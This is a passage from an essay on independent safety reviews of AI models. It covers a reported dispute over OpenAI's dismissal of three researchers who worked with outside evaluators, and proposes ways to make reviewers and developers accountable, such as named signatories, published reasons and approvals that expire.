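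OpenAI denies that it fired the three employees for raising safety concerns. It said that using Signal was against the rules but wasn't the only reason for the firings. It also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

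The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says a manager told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Wang, by contrast, was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals.

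By early December, neither side had published evidence that would let outsiders decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't disclose without revealing secrets or risking a lawsuit, the researchers may be right that the company was punishing them for safety work, or both accounts may be partly true.

Whoever is right, other employees who don't know which conversations are allowed have good reason to avoid evaluators altogether. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November agreements set some rules, including lists of approved contacts, but all three researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access.

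Anthropic's more open arrangement with METR is better for candour, but it excludes model architecture, which is at the centre of the OpenAI leak investigation. Architecture details are commercially valuable secrets, but they can also determine how much of a model's reasoning people can monitor. A reviewer who can't ask about them has to rely on the developer for a fact on which her conclusion may depend.

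### Ways to make someone answer

The easiest remedy is for the reviewer to write down what she did not check. In the cyber example, she could have written: "I relied on the company's count of twelve. I reran none of the failures. If repeated attempts bring the count to twenty, my conclusion is wrong." The head of safety would then have had trouble treating her agreement as proof. Such statements lose their value if they become long disclaimers to protect the reviewer, so she should list only the omissions that could change her conclusion.

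Named signatories would help with the problem of many hands. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their companies' accounts personally. Charnock and colleagues want each AI developer to make a senior safety employee formally accountable for its response to an assessment. The reviewer's lead assessor should sign as well. A named signatory can become a scapegoat, particularly without the power to delay a release. At the fictional company, the head of safety had that power but hadn't read the appendix. His signature should therefore cover a short list of unresolved objections, placed directly above it.

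The developer should keep its duty to operate the system safely, whatever the reviewer concludes. Britain's offshore regime works this way. Boeing's case shows why approval is weak evidence of safety when the regulator didn't understand what it was approving. This remedy probably does more than any other to keep the developer checking its system. A legislature could cap damages and still refuse to treat approval as a complete defence.

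Publishing reasons makes both layers easier to question. A reviewer who has to explain why she accepted one attempt per network may realize she has no good reason. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, with a timetable, and to explain any they reject. Some reasons will have to stay secret, especially in reviews of weapons or cyber capabilities, but a public body could read the full version and check that the published summary is fair.

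If the developer ignores a serious finding, the reviewer needs someone else to report it to. METR's three-week test at Anthropic apparently had no formal procedure for this. Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring within 24 hours, so METR didn't need one that time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that, while assessments remain voluntary, developers may refuse to admit evaluators who can report concerns to the government. A legal duty to report imminent dangers would solve this if the body receiving the reports had the power and staff to act on them.

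An approval should also expire. It could name the version of the model, its tools and its safeguards, and lapse after six months, or sooner if any of these changes materially. The Nimrod kept flying with refuelling equipment that engineers had added years before anyone wrote its safety case, which shows how long an old change can go unexamined. Many changes are visible only to the developer, so it should have to report them, and the six-month limit provides some protection if it doesn't. Fully reviewing every small update would soon overwhelm the few qualified evaluators. For minor changes, the developer's signatory could confirm in writing that the old conclusion still holds, and would be accountable if it didn't.
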